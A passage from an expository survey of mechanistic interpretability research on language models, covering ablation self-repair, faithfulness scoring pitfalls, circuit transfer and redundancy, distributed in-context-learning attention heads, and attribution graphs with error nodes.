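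Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers have responded. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

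Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of "baseball". After researchers ablate it, a later attention layer adds 0.9 more, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lower it by 0.5 less. The logit therefore falls by only 0.6, because the later layers offset 70 percent of the loss. This is about the average that McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. Towards the later layers, more of the recovery came from MLPs lowering the logit less, and less came from attention layers adding more to it.

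A researcher who ranks components by the damage from ablating them will underrate those whose loss the model can compensate for. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the model may be more likely to compensate for more important components. In their experiment, compensation was usually incomplete, so ablations still provide some information. The experiment treated each attention layer as a unit, so it can't show which heads take over or whether the same ones do so on every prompt.

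It isn't obvious why training would protect a model against an event that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that components sometimes break during training and that models learn to compensate, but they didn't test this.

Some apparent self-repair may come from ordinary interactions between layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote to the residual stream. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and layers corrected more when the previous layer's contribution was stronger. If a layer writes a signal of strength 5 and the next layer normally removes 2, ablating the first layer reduces the signal by only 3, even if no backup becomes active. They did not find this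 pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

### How the method changes the score

A circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Zero, mean and resample ablation replace the activations outside the circuit with different values, and these values affect the components inside it. Wang and colleagues abandoned zero ablation because it gave noisy results.

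The score also depends on whether a circuit is defined as a set of components or a set of connections. Suppose a discovery method selects only one of a head's 30 outgoing connections. An edge-level test keeps that connection and replaces the signals on the other 29. A source-level test keeps all 30 because the head belongs to the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that source-level testing could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Much of that accuracy came from connections the discovery method had rejected.

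A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while failing on individual sentences, because $F$ in the formula is an average over sentences. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 0 on one and 7 on the other, the circuit gets a perfect score without matching the model on either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso in which the indirect-object circuit failed systematically on certain ordinary inputs.

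Not every terrible score on a single input reveals a bad circuit, though. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most extreme scores come from how researchers define the measure. Many studies divide the circuit's effect by the model's:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{change in the circuit's output}}{\text{change in the model's output}}\right|$$

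Unfaithfulness is the circuit's error divided by the change in the model's output when researchers switch from one prompt to a contrasting one, such as from a plural subject to a singular one. If the switch changes the model's output by 0.60 and the circuit's by 0.54, unfaithfulness is 0.1. If it changes the model's by 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.08, unfaithfulness is 3, although the circuit is off by 0.06 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores tended to occur where the model's output changed little. Researchers looking for real failures on single inputs should therefore check absolute errors as well as ratios.

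### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness both to check circuits and to choose between them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of equal size is also the better one. They scored faithfulness on one set of prompts by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the model's answer on new prompts or, in a task about comparing years, a correct answer. They always used resample ablation for this second test.

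Four automated methods generated the circuits. ACDC tests connections one by one and removes those that have little effect on the output. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients at points between two inputs. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows how often the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score on four tasks in pretrained language models, and the average loss in agreement, in percentage points, from choosing that circuit.

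| Method | Misranked, resample ablation | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

With zero ablation, using faithfulness to pick the better circuit was not much better than choosing at random. The loss of 11.75 points is the worst case in the table and comes from one method combined with the crudest kind of ablation. Under resample ablation, picking the wrong circuit led to a loss of only 1 to 2 points. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts per task, so one point corresponds to a single prompt, and some of these reversals may be noise. The comparison also puts zero ablation at a disadvantage, because the test that defines the better circuit uses resample ablation.

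This error can occur with faithfulness even when no discovery method is involved. Geng and colleagues took published circuits, replaced some of their components, and compared the altered versions. Under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4 to 8 percent of pairs in the language models. For the year-comparison task, switching to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4 to 53.4 percent on the same circuits.

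The published circuits varied widely in quality. The indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99 percent of new prompts, but a circuit with 24 connections for completing Python documentation did so on only 34 percent.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to replacing the signals outside a circuit, which puts its components in conditions that never occur in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and counted the pair as a success if any one worked, so the figure overstates how reliably the remedy works. The result does show that the ranking often depends on a few signals that neither circuit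 includes. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

### Rewording the task

A circuit can also pass every test on one set of sentences but omit parts the model uses on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, keeping the top 5 percent of connections. They checked whether each circuit worked on another variant of the same task.

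| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the box task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of them. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen for questions about the first object in the list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A researcher who asked only about the first object would have found the circuit convincing and missed this drop.

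The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for variants of one task. When only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, just as a method that handles three names might also handle two. The totals depend heavily on the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs.

Mixing examples doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit can have high faithfulness on a varied dataset and still combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama on an equal mixture of addition and box prompts, and found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on only one of these tasks scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two circuits, with 15 percent of its connections found only in the addition circuit and 55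 percent only in the box circuit. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group.

Wu and colleagues also found that the circuit depends on how the prompt is worded. They extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement. The circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no connections. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can ever find a comprehensive circuit for that task.

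### Different circuits for the same computation

But two circuits can have different connections and still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a task in which a model sees a sequence of unrelated tokens, then sees the start of the sequence again and has to continue it. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three runs for each model and set of tokens.

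Circuits for rare tokens looked different from those for common tokens and were larger. A researcher could easily have mistaken these differences for evidence of a special mechanism for rare words, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the ranges achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same frequency range also produced different circuits that did the same job.

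The likely reason is redundancy. If a model has two interchangeable routes, ACDC can discard either one but must then keep the other, and small differences in the examples can decide which. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components. The study examined connections between whole heads and MLPs, so it could have missed differences within a component.

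Transfer is therefore a better test than overlap, and the results of Rai and colleagues support this. Pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions had a median overlap of 0.54, almost the same as the 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. (Overlap here is the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit.) Pairs that didn't transfer had a somewhat lower overlap of 0.45. By the same reasoning, the two groups of circuits that Wu and colleagues found could be different mechanisms or interchangeable routes, and we can't tell which from their lack of overlap.

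Runs also vary simply because researchers find circuits with a limited sample of prompts. Wu and colleagues showed that EAP-IG can select noticeably different connections when run on new prompts from the same source. Their alternative method, which tracks more carefully how each activation changes between two inputs, was at least as stable and often more so. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping only connections that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit, but it could discard redundant routes that the model uses, because each run may keep a different one.

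In very small networks, researchers can count every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits that each did this perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. Many of these explanations give incompatible accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer.

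The median number of explanations grew with the size of the network, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which suggests that networks with less spare capacity have fewer alternative explanations. Large language models have far more components but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

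The 85 circuits had to pass only a test of faithfulness. A test of completeness would rule out some of them. If two circuits with no hidden neurons in common are both sufficient, the network still works after all the neurons of one are removed, so neither is complete alone. A complete circuit would have to include both, and with many alternatives it would soon contain most of the network. It would then describe the network more accurately but be less useful as a simplification. Completeness also wouldn't settle which of several logical interpretations of the same neurons is right. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

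### A search for backups that found none

Redundancy can be hard to find. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models use a verb to predict whether a person or a thing comes next. The next noun after "The bridge was inspected by the" should be a person, while after "The bridge was flooded by the" it should be something like a storm. They compared the average logits of about 400 to 450 nouns for people with those of a similar number of nouns for things.

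One study used EAP-IG to find a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 in each of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped by 80 to 100 percent. All the prompts had the same template, which may help explain why the circuits were so stable.

Punzo and colleagues then removed each circuit from its model and searched what was left for another one. The best circuit they found in each of the four models had a faithfulness below 0.001. They repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections.

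| Model | Faithfulness left after removing 20 connections | Best circuit found in the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 |

No other tested set of 20 connections did comparable damage, and the most damaging of them still left a faithfulness of 0.58. This is good evidence that circuit discovery can identify connections a model needs, and that self-repair has limits.

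Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their search might have missed a backup that is too spread out, or one that appears only with different prompts or a different measure. The circuits also omit parts of the models that are used in related situations. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the kind of nouns to predict, the circuits were right 5 to 52 percent of the time, compared with 84 to 94 percent for the full models.

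The search could also have missed a backup. Removing 20 connections had already destroyed almost all of the behaviour, so hardly anything remained to find. That would happen if there were no backup, or if the backup depended on some of the same connections. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Cutting it could disable both the main route and any backup.

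Ablating the first MLP in GPT-2 small makes the model prefer the wrong name in the indirect-object task, even though it has eight backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found those backup heads because they ablated only the name movers, which act near the end of the process, and left the earlier steps intact. A comparable test of the animacy circuit would remove only its later connections and then search again.

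## A behaviour carried by many weak attention heads

When researchers removed MLPs from GPT-2 small one at a time, nearly all of them looked dispensable for the indirect-object task, although the model needed them as a group. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found the same thing among attention heads in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

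### Labelling sentences from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. Gao and Gao gave the models up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and one of two labels. In their opening illustration, a complaint about cold soup has the label "bar" and a sentence about a gorgeous evening has the label "foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and if that sentence is another complaint, the model should continue with "bar". The model can't have learned this meaning of "bar" in training, so it has to get it from the prompt.

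The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong label. In Qwen, with twelve examples and invented labels, it averages 0.68 nats, which makes the correct label about twice as probable as the wrong one. The mechanism has three main steps.

1. In the middle layers, about twenty "writer" heads attend from each label to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class to the label's residual stream. The label's position now holds both the label and the kind of sentence it followed.
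2. At the final arrow, the model computes the class of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels into the arrow's stream.
3. Later heads and MLPs turn what the readers collected into logits, while about two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of whichever label came last.

The brakes offset a bias in the readers, which attend more to recent labels. (When no label in the prompt repeats, the readers tend to attend to the first token, an attention sink, and copy nothing useful.)

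The evidence for the first two steps comes from patching. An attention head uses two sets of numbers at each earlier position: the keys determine how much it attends there, and the values determine what it copies. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the values at the label positions in Qwen's layers 21 to 29 carried 86 percent of the effect. When they replaced one example with a sentence of the other class, the keys at those positions carried about 82 percent. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the readers match sentences by class, not wording.

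### What a search one head at a time misses

Gao and Gao then mean-ablated heads at the final arrow, first one at a time and then in groups. The table gives the change in margin, in nats, with twelve examples.

| Model | Group | Largest effect of one head | Whole group removed | Random group of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20 readers | −0.09 | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 brakes | +0.13 | +1.39 | +0.22 |
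| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 readers | −0.09 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 brakes | +0.12 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Gao and Gao tested all 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 of Llama. No single head moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 moved it by 0.03 or less. A researcher who saw only these results could reasonably conclude that no heads in Llama hold the margin down. Yet removing 24 of these heads together raised the margin by 1.90 nats (95 percent interval 1.12 to 2.67), which multiplies the odds of the correct label by almost seven. At least seven of the 24 must have had single effects of 0.03 or less, so an ordinary cutoff would have excluded them.

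Gao and Gao used the single-head results to rank the heads and choose the 24. Treating each small effect as zero would have been a mistake. When most effects are close to the noise, some heads will rank highly by luck, so it is important to test the group on new prompts. With only six examples in the prompt, Llama's brakes still had a clear effect (+0.57, against +0.16 for random heads), but Gao and Gao could not detect an effect from its readers.

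Adding up the effects of removing each head alone wouldn't have predicted the effect of removing them as a group either. In layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, the individual effects of the heads that Gao and Gao had not yet assigned a role almost cancelled out, summing to −0.01 nats on prompts with rare-word labels. Removing all of these heads at once worsened performance by 0.36 nats. Some of them had looked harmful because removing them alone helped, but it no longer helped once the others were gone.

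### The gain bound

A head can have a small single effect because it contributes little, or because other heads compensate when it is missing, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. To separate these, Gao and Gao measured what each head adds to the answer while the model runs normally. Since the residual stream is a sum, so is the margin $M$:

$$M = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l\Big)$$

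Here $e$ is the original token vector, $a_i$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the heads and MLPs, $w$ is the direction that separates the two labels' logits, and $\rho$ is the number the final normalisation divides by. In Qwen, this sum matched the model's margin with an average error of 0.045 nats.

No head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the margin. If the heads' direct contributions supply the whole margin $M$ and none exceeds $\beta$, there must be at least $M/\beta$ heads, which Gao and Gao call the gain bound. With a limit of 0.2 nats per head, a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads, because 1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5.

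The average margin was only 0.68 nats, though, which requires at least four heads at up to 0.2 nats each. The 1.3 figure is how much the margin shifts when the new sentence changes class. One head can contribute up to 0.4 nats to that shift by going from +0.2 to −0.2, so the minimum is again four. It actually took 14 heads to account for half of the shift and 46 to account for 80 percent, much more than either minimum.

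Gao and Gao argue that the model has to use so many heads because each head's output is limited, not because single heads lack signal. The bound doesn't establish this for the reader heads, because it limits only what a head writes directly into the answer, and reader heads mostly work through later components. Attention in the last six layers wrote 0.66 of the 0.68 nats, while attention in the reader heads' layers wrote 0.14 (the sum exceeds 0.68 because the late MLPs pushed the other way). A single reader head could write very little directly and still control everything after it. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 come fairly close to this. They compute the class of the new sentence, and patching just those two produced 40 percent of the swing.

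Their own test of the argument also gave evidence against it. If the readers lack only output strength, a few stronger ones should replace the whole group. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels and 0.25 with symbol labels such as "foo", while doubling three random heads raised it by 0.04 or less. But the three readers could not replace the other seventeen in the group.

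| Intervention | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the other seventeen readers | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Remove them and multiply the three by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Multiplying by eight made things worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. Noise may also explain part of the result. A typical reader's attention scores are 0.2 to 0.4 nats higher for matching labels, but they also vary by about 0.5 nats from one label to the next. Combining many readers would average out some of that variation, whereas amplifying only three increases the variation along with the signal. Large multipliers can also push the model into states it doesn't normally reach, and multiplying by eight did harm even with all the readers in place.

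Two other results bear on the gain argument. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would worsen performance by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured drop was 0.16 nats, with an interval that included zero. A tiny transformer they trained on an artificial version of the task reached margins near 10 nats with only one or two readers, which fits the idea that a model with strong enough heads doesn't need many of them. It is still unclear why the big models never developed such heads.

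### From 67 heads to 189

Qwen has 1,152 attention heads. To test whether the ones they had identified were enough, Gao and Gao kept those heads and the late MLPs and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow. Everything before the arrow ran normally, including the storage of classes at the labels, so the experiment tests only how the model reads out its answer.

They first kept 67 heads and replaced the output of the others, and the result depended on the replacement value. When they used each head's average output over ordinary text, the margin fell from 0.55 to −0.88 with symbol labels and from 1.13 to −0.79 with rare words. Keeping 67 random heads gave similar margins (−0.79 and −0.83), and keeping none did no worse. The average outputs were far from what the heads normally produce on such prompts, and replacing about a thousand heads with them disrupted the late layers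 so badly that the test couldn't be used to tell a good set of heads from a bad one.

The test did distinguish them when the replacement came from other prompts with the same two labels, so that the circuit only had to choose between those labels. This kind of replacement is easy to get wrong. In their first version, Gao and Gao took each replacement from the next prompt in the dataset, which had the same sentences with a different pair of labels. The heads they meant to disable therefore still carried information about the right answer. As a result, a circuit that was 0.28 nats worse than the full model appeared to be 0.49 nats better.

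Gao and Gao enlarged the circuit twice. They first screened the remaining heads in layers 0 to 27 one by one and added twelve, four of which were readers that had ranked just outside the top twenty. They then added 110 more heads. The table shows the margin under resample ablation.

| Heads kept in Qwen3-4B | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
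| Random set of about that size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 identified heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of that size | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The 79 heads kept 49 percent of the margin with symbols and 59 percent with rare words.

The other 110 had escaped because of the labels. Researchers have a good reason to use invented labels, which is that the model can't fall back on what the words mean. But when Gao and Gao used real words, such as "animal" and "food" for sentences about animals and food, the circuit they had so far was badly incomplete. To measure this, they ran each prompt twice, once with the natural labels and once with the two labels exchanged, and split the margin into two parts:

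$$R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}$$

$R$ is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and $P$ is the part that follows the meaning of the words. Qwen's margin was 5.40 with natural labels and 0.35 with exchanged ones, so $R$ was about 2.9 and $P$ about 2.5. With only the heads identified so far, about a quarter of $R$ remained.

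A new screen using prompts with real words found 73 more heads in layers 16 to 27 and 37 in layers 28 to 35. They were a mixture of readers, brakes and heads that help write the logits. Gao and Gao had expected at most ten in layers 28 to 35, because the screen with invented labels had suggested that nothing was missing there. When the labels are invented, these heads attend to much the same positions but barely affect the answer. Their explanation is that many more heads can turn a word like "animal" into a logit than can do this for an arbitrary token. Adding the 110 heads brought the circuit within 0.16 nats of the full model's $R$, while a random set of 189 heads lost all of it.

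On invented labels, however, the 79-head circuit is more faithful to the full model than the 189-head circuit. Its margin differs from the full model's by 0.28 and 0.47 nats, compared with 0.89 and 1.26 for the larger circuit. The larger circuit's margin is too high because many of the heads it leaves out reduce it. Gao and Gao call the larger circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads in those layers no longer lowers the margin. Their claim covers only the heads that support the right answer. To pass the usual completeness test, the circuit would also need the heads that reduce the margin.

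### What stays outside the account

The other gap is in the early layers. With the 79-head circuit, removing all the remaining heads in layers 0 to 19 at the final arrow caused a loss of 0.16 nats with symbols and 0.29 with rare words. But when Gao and Gao tested all 640 heads in those layers one at a time, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02. Adding the four with the largest effects to the circuit didn't close the gap. An average loss of 0.0005 nats per head would account for the larger figure, and no experiment on 144 prompts could detect an effect that small in a single head. Gao and Gao treat these layers as the circuit's input, which is a sensible boundary but leaves the computation in them undescribed.

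The pull of word meaning also comes mostly from outside the circuit. Removing the MLPs outside the circuit caused a loss of 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with symbols. Removing the unidentified late heads raised $P$ by about 2 nats in all three models, so they normally suppress the influence of word meaning. Those heads may help explain why larger models are more likely to follow the examples when the labels contradict the words' meanings. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the total suppression of word meaning rose from 1.7 to 4.0 nats, and the margin with exchanged labels rose with it, from −0.03 to 1.05. Four models from one family aren't enough to establish that the stronger suppression caused the larger margin.

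### Describing a population instead of a list

Many circuit analyses aim for a minimal set of components, but no single reader or brake is necessary here while the others are running. Gao and Gao did not run the usual minimality test. They propose stating whether a few heads or a population of heads carries out each step. For a population, researchers would report the effect of removing it as a group, compared with removing random heads from the same layers, and the direction in activation space that its members read from or write to.

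The reader heads are an example. For each one, one can calculate the direction in the arrow's residual stream that would make the head attend more to labels of one class. If the readers form a population, the two heads that compute the new sentence's class should write mainly in the space these directions span. That space contained 64 percent of their output, while a random subspace of the same size would have contained 4 percent.

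Some steps are concentrated in a few components. The same two heads do a large share of one job, and only 3 of 72 groups of value vectors carry about half of the information about which label is which. A researcher looking for strong single components would have found these parts of the mechanism and missed the rest.

The main findings deserve to be taken seriously because Gao and Gao confirmed each group of heads on fresh prompts, compared it with random heads, wrote down many predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed. Both populations appeared in all three models, although the circuits differed in size, with 122 heads in SmolLM3 and 163 in Llama. But the fresh prompts came from the same pools of sentences, so they are a weak test of other wordings. The task is narrow, with two classes, short sentences and at most twelve examples. The results show that a model can rely on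 heads that look negligible one by one, but not how much of a model's other behaviour depends on such heads.

### Is a head the right unit?

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) found that a head's importance depends on which other heads are active. The researchers fitted a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every head in a model together, looking for settings that preserve performance with as many heads turned down as possible. They did this ten times from different random starts. On syntax tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, 68 percent of heads helped in at least one run, but only 1.5 percent helped in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 75 and 25 percent. This looks more like a choice between overlapping sets of heads than a sum of small contributions, and a single run would have shown only one of those sets.

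Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports the opposite for some models. In three Qwen2.5 models, removing between one and six heads did 80 percent of the possible damage on three tasks, while the same level of damage in Pythia models took removing between 2 and 135. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Grouped-query attention can't be enough to concentrate a behaviour, because all three models that Gao and Gao studied use it too. Several of the decisive heads in Qwen2.5 were in the first layer, where an ablation can disrupt everything that follows, so they may not be where the model performs the task.

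A behaviour spread across heads might still be compact in some other unit. Heads may be too coarse, as Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) argue in *Beyond Components*, where they describe several overlapping functions within one head. A single mechanism may also be split across heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke a small model's weight matrices into simple pieces, trained so that only a few matter on any given token and the rest can be removed in any combination, even one chosen to do the most harm. Because all the heads in a layer share the same large matrices, one piece can span several heads.

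In the model's second attention layer, one head put about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. Most other heads in the layer did the same more weakly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour in all of them to a single pair of matrix pieces. Removing one of the two sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them, while removing any other piece of the same matrix had no visible effect. The piece from the pair mattered on 97 percent of tokens, so a rule that discards dense components would have discarded it.

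That model had only 67 million parameters and four layers, and attending to the previous token is much simpler than matching sentences by class. Nobody has yet decomposed the ninety reader heads in this way. The writer heads might allow a shorter description, because for any one task they all write the class along a single direction.

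## Attribution graphs and their error nodes

An attribution graph maps, for one prompt, how much each latent contributes to later latents and to the output. It also includes error nodes, which hold whatever the latents failed to reproduce, so researchers can measure part of what they have left unexplained. A circuit of attention heads includes nothing to represent what researchers failed to find. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current method at Anthropic.

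### Building a graph for one prompt

The latents come from a transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its latents can replace the MLP's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million for an 18-layer research model.

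1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the numbers its normalisation steps divide by, and the output of every MLP.
2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder's latents. At every layer and token position they add an error node, which holds the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's version.
3. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their recorded values.
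4. They calculate how much each token, latent and error node contributes to each later latent and to the output.
5. They prune the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output.

Because of the error nodes, the rebuilt model's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed even if the transcoder's latents never become active, because the error nodes would then hold the whole output of every MLP.

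Freezing makes the contributions linear. If node $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of the frozen paths from $s$ to latent $t$, then the input to $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Each term in a latent's input is one connection in the graph. Tokens and error nodes count as having an activation of 1. If a latent receives 4 from a token, 3 from an earlier latent, −1 from another latent and 2 from an error node, its input is 8, and it is active if 8 exceeds its threshold.

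The arithmetic is exact, but it describes the rebuilt model, and the original might work differently. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by ablating latents in the original model on 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also perturbed both models in the same way. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions.

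Those interventions also suggest that the latents capture mechanisms incompletely. To change the model's answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. One likely reason is that some of the same information also travels through parts of the model that the chosen latents don't cover.

### The replacement and completeness scores

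Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give exact formulas for both in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They first take the absolute value of every contribution and divide it by the total going into its target, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. A node's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all paths from the node to the output, where a path's strength is the product of the normalized contributions along it.

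The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through latents alone. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, so the rest of the influence comes from error nodes.

The completeness score asks how much of each node's own input comes from something other than error, and averages the answer over the latents and the output:

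$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v b_v f_v}{\sum_v b_v}$$

Here $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that isn't error, and $b_v$ is the node's influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1.

Suppose the output takes 0.7 of its input from a latent F and 0.3 from an error node. F takes 0.8 from tokens and 0.2 from another error node. The only path free of error goes from the tokens through F, so the replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The remaining 0.44 consists of 0.3 that reaches the output directly from error and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 that arrives through F. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and an error-free share of 0.7, and F has a weight of 0.7 and an error-free share of 0.8:

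$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.7} = \frac{1.26}{1.7} \approx 0.74$$

The scores differ because errors compound along a path. If every node gets 90 percent of its input from sources other than error, completeness is 0.9 regardless of path length, but the replacement score is 0.81 for paths of two steps and 0.59 for paths of five.

The table gives measured values. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with ordinary transcoders, one per layer, and published both scores for one example prompt. Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the active latents in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and averaged the results over 100 prompts.

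| Transcoder | Model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| One per layer | 18-layer model | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Cross-layer, JumpReLU | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-layer, TopK within each layer | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer, TopK across a batch of tokens | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-layer, TopK across all layers | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.617 | 0.902 |

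Path length explains most of the gap between the first two rows. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power of 3.7 gives 0.40. Both results are close to the measured replacement scores, although the measured scores came from a different prompt.

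Even with the best of the four designs for Qwen3, paths that start at an error node account for 38 percent of the influence on the output. Scores can be higher in smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

### What the scores reward

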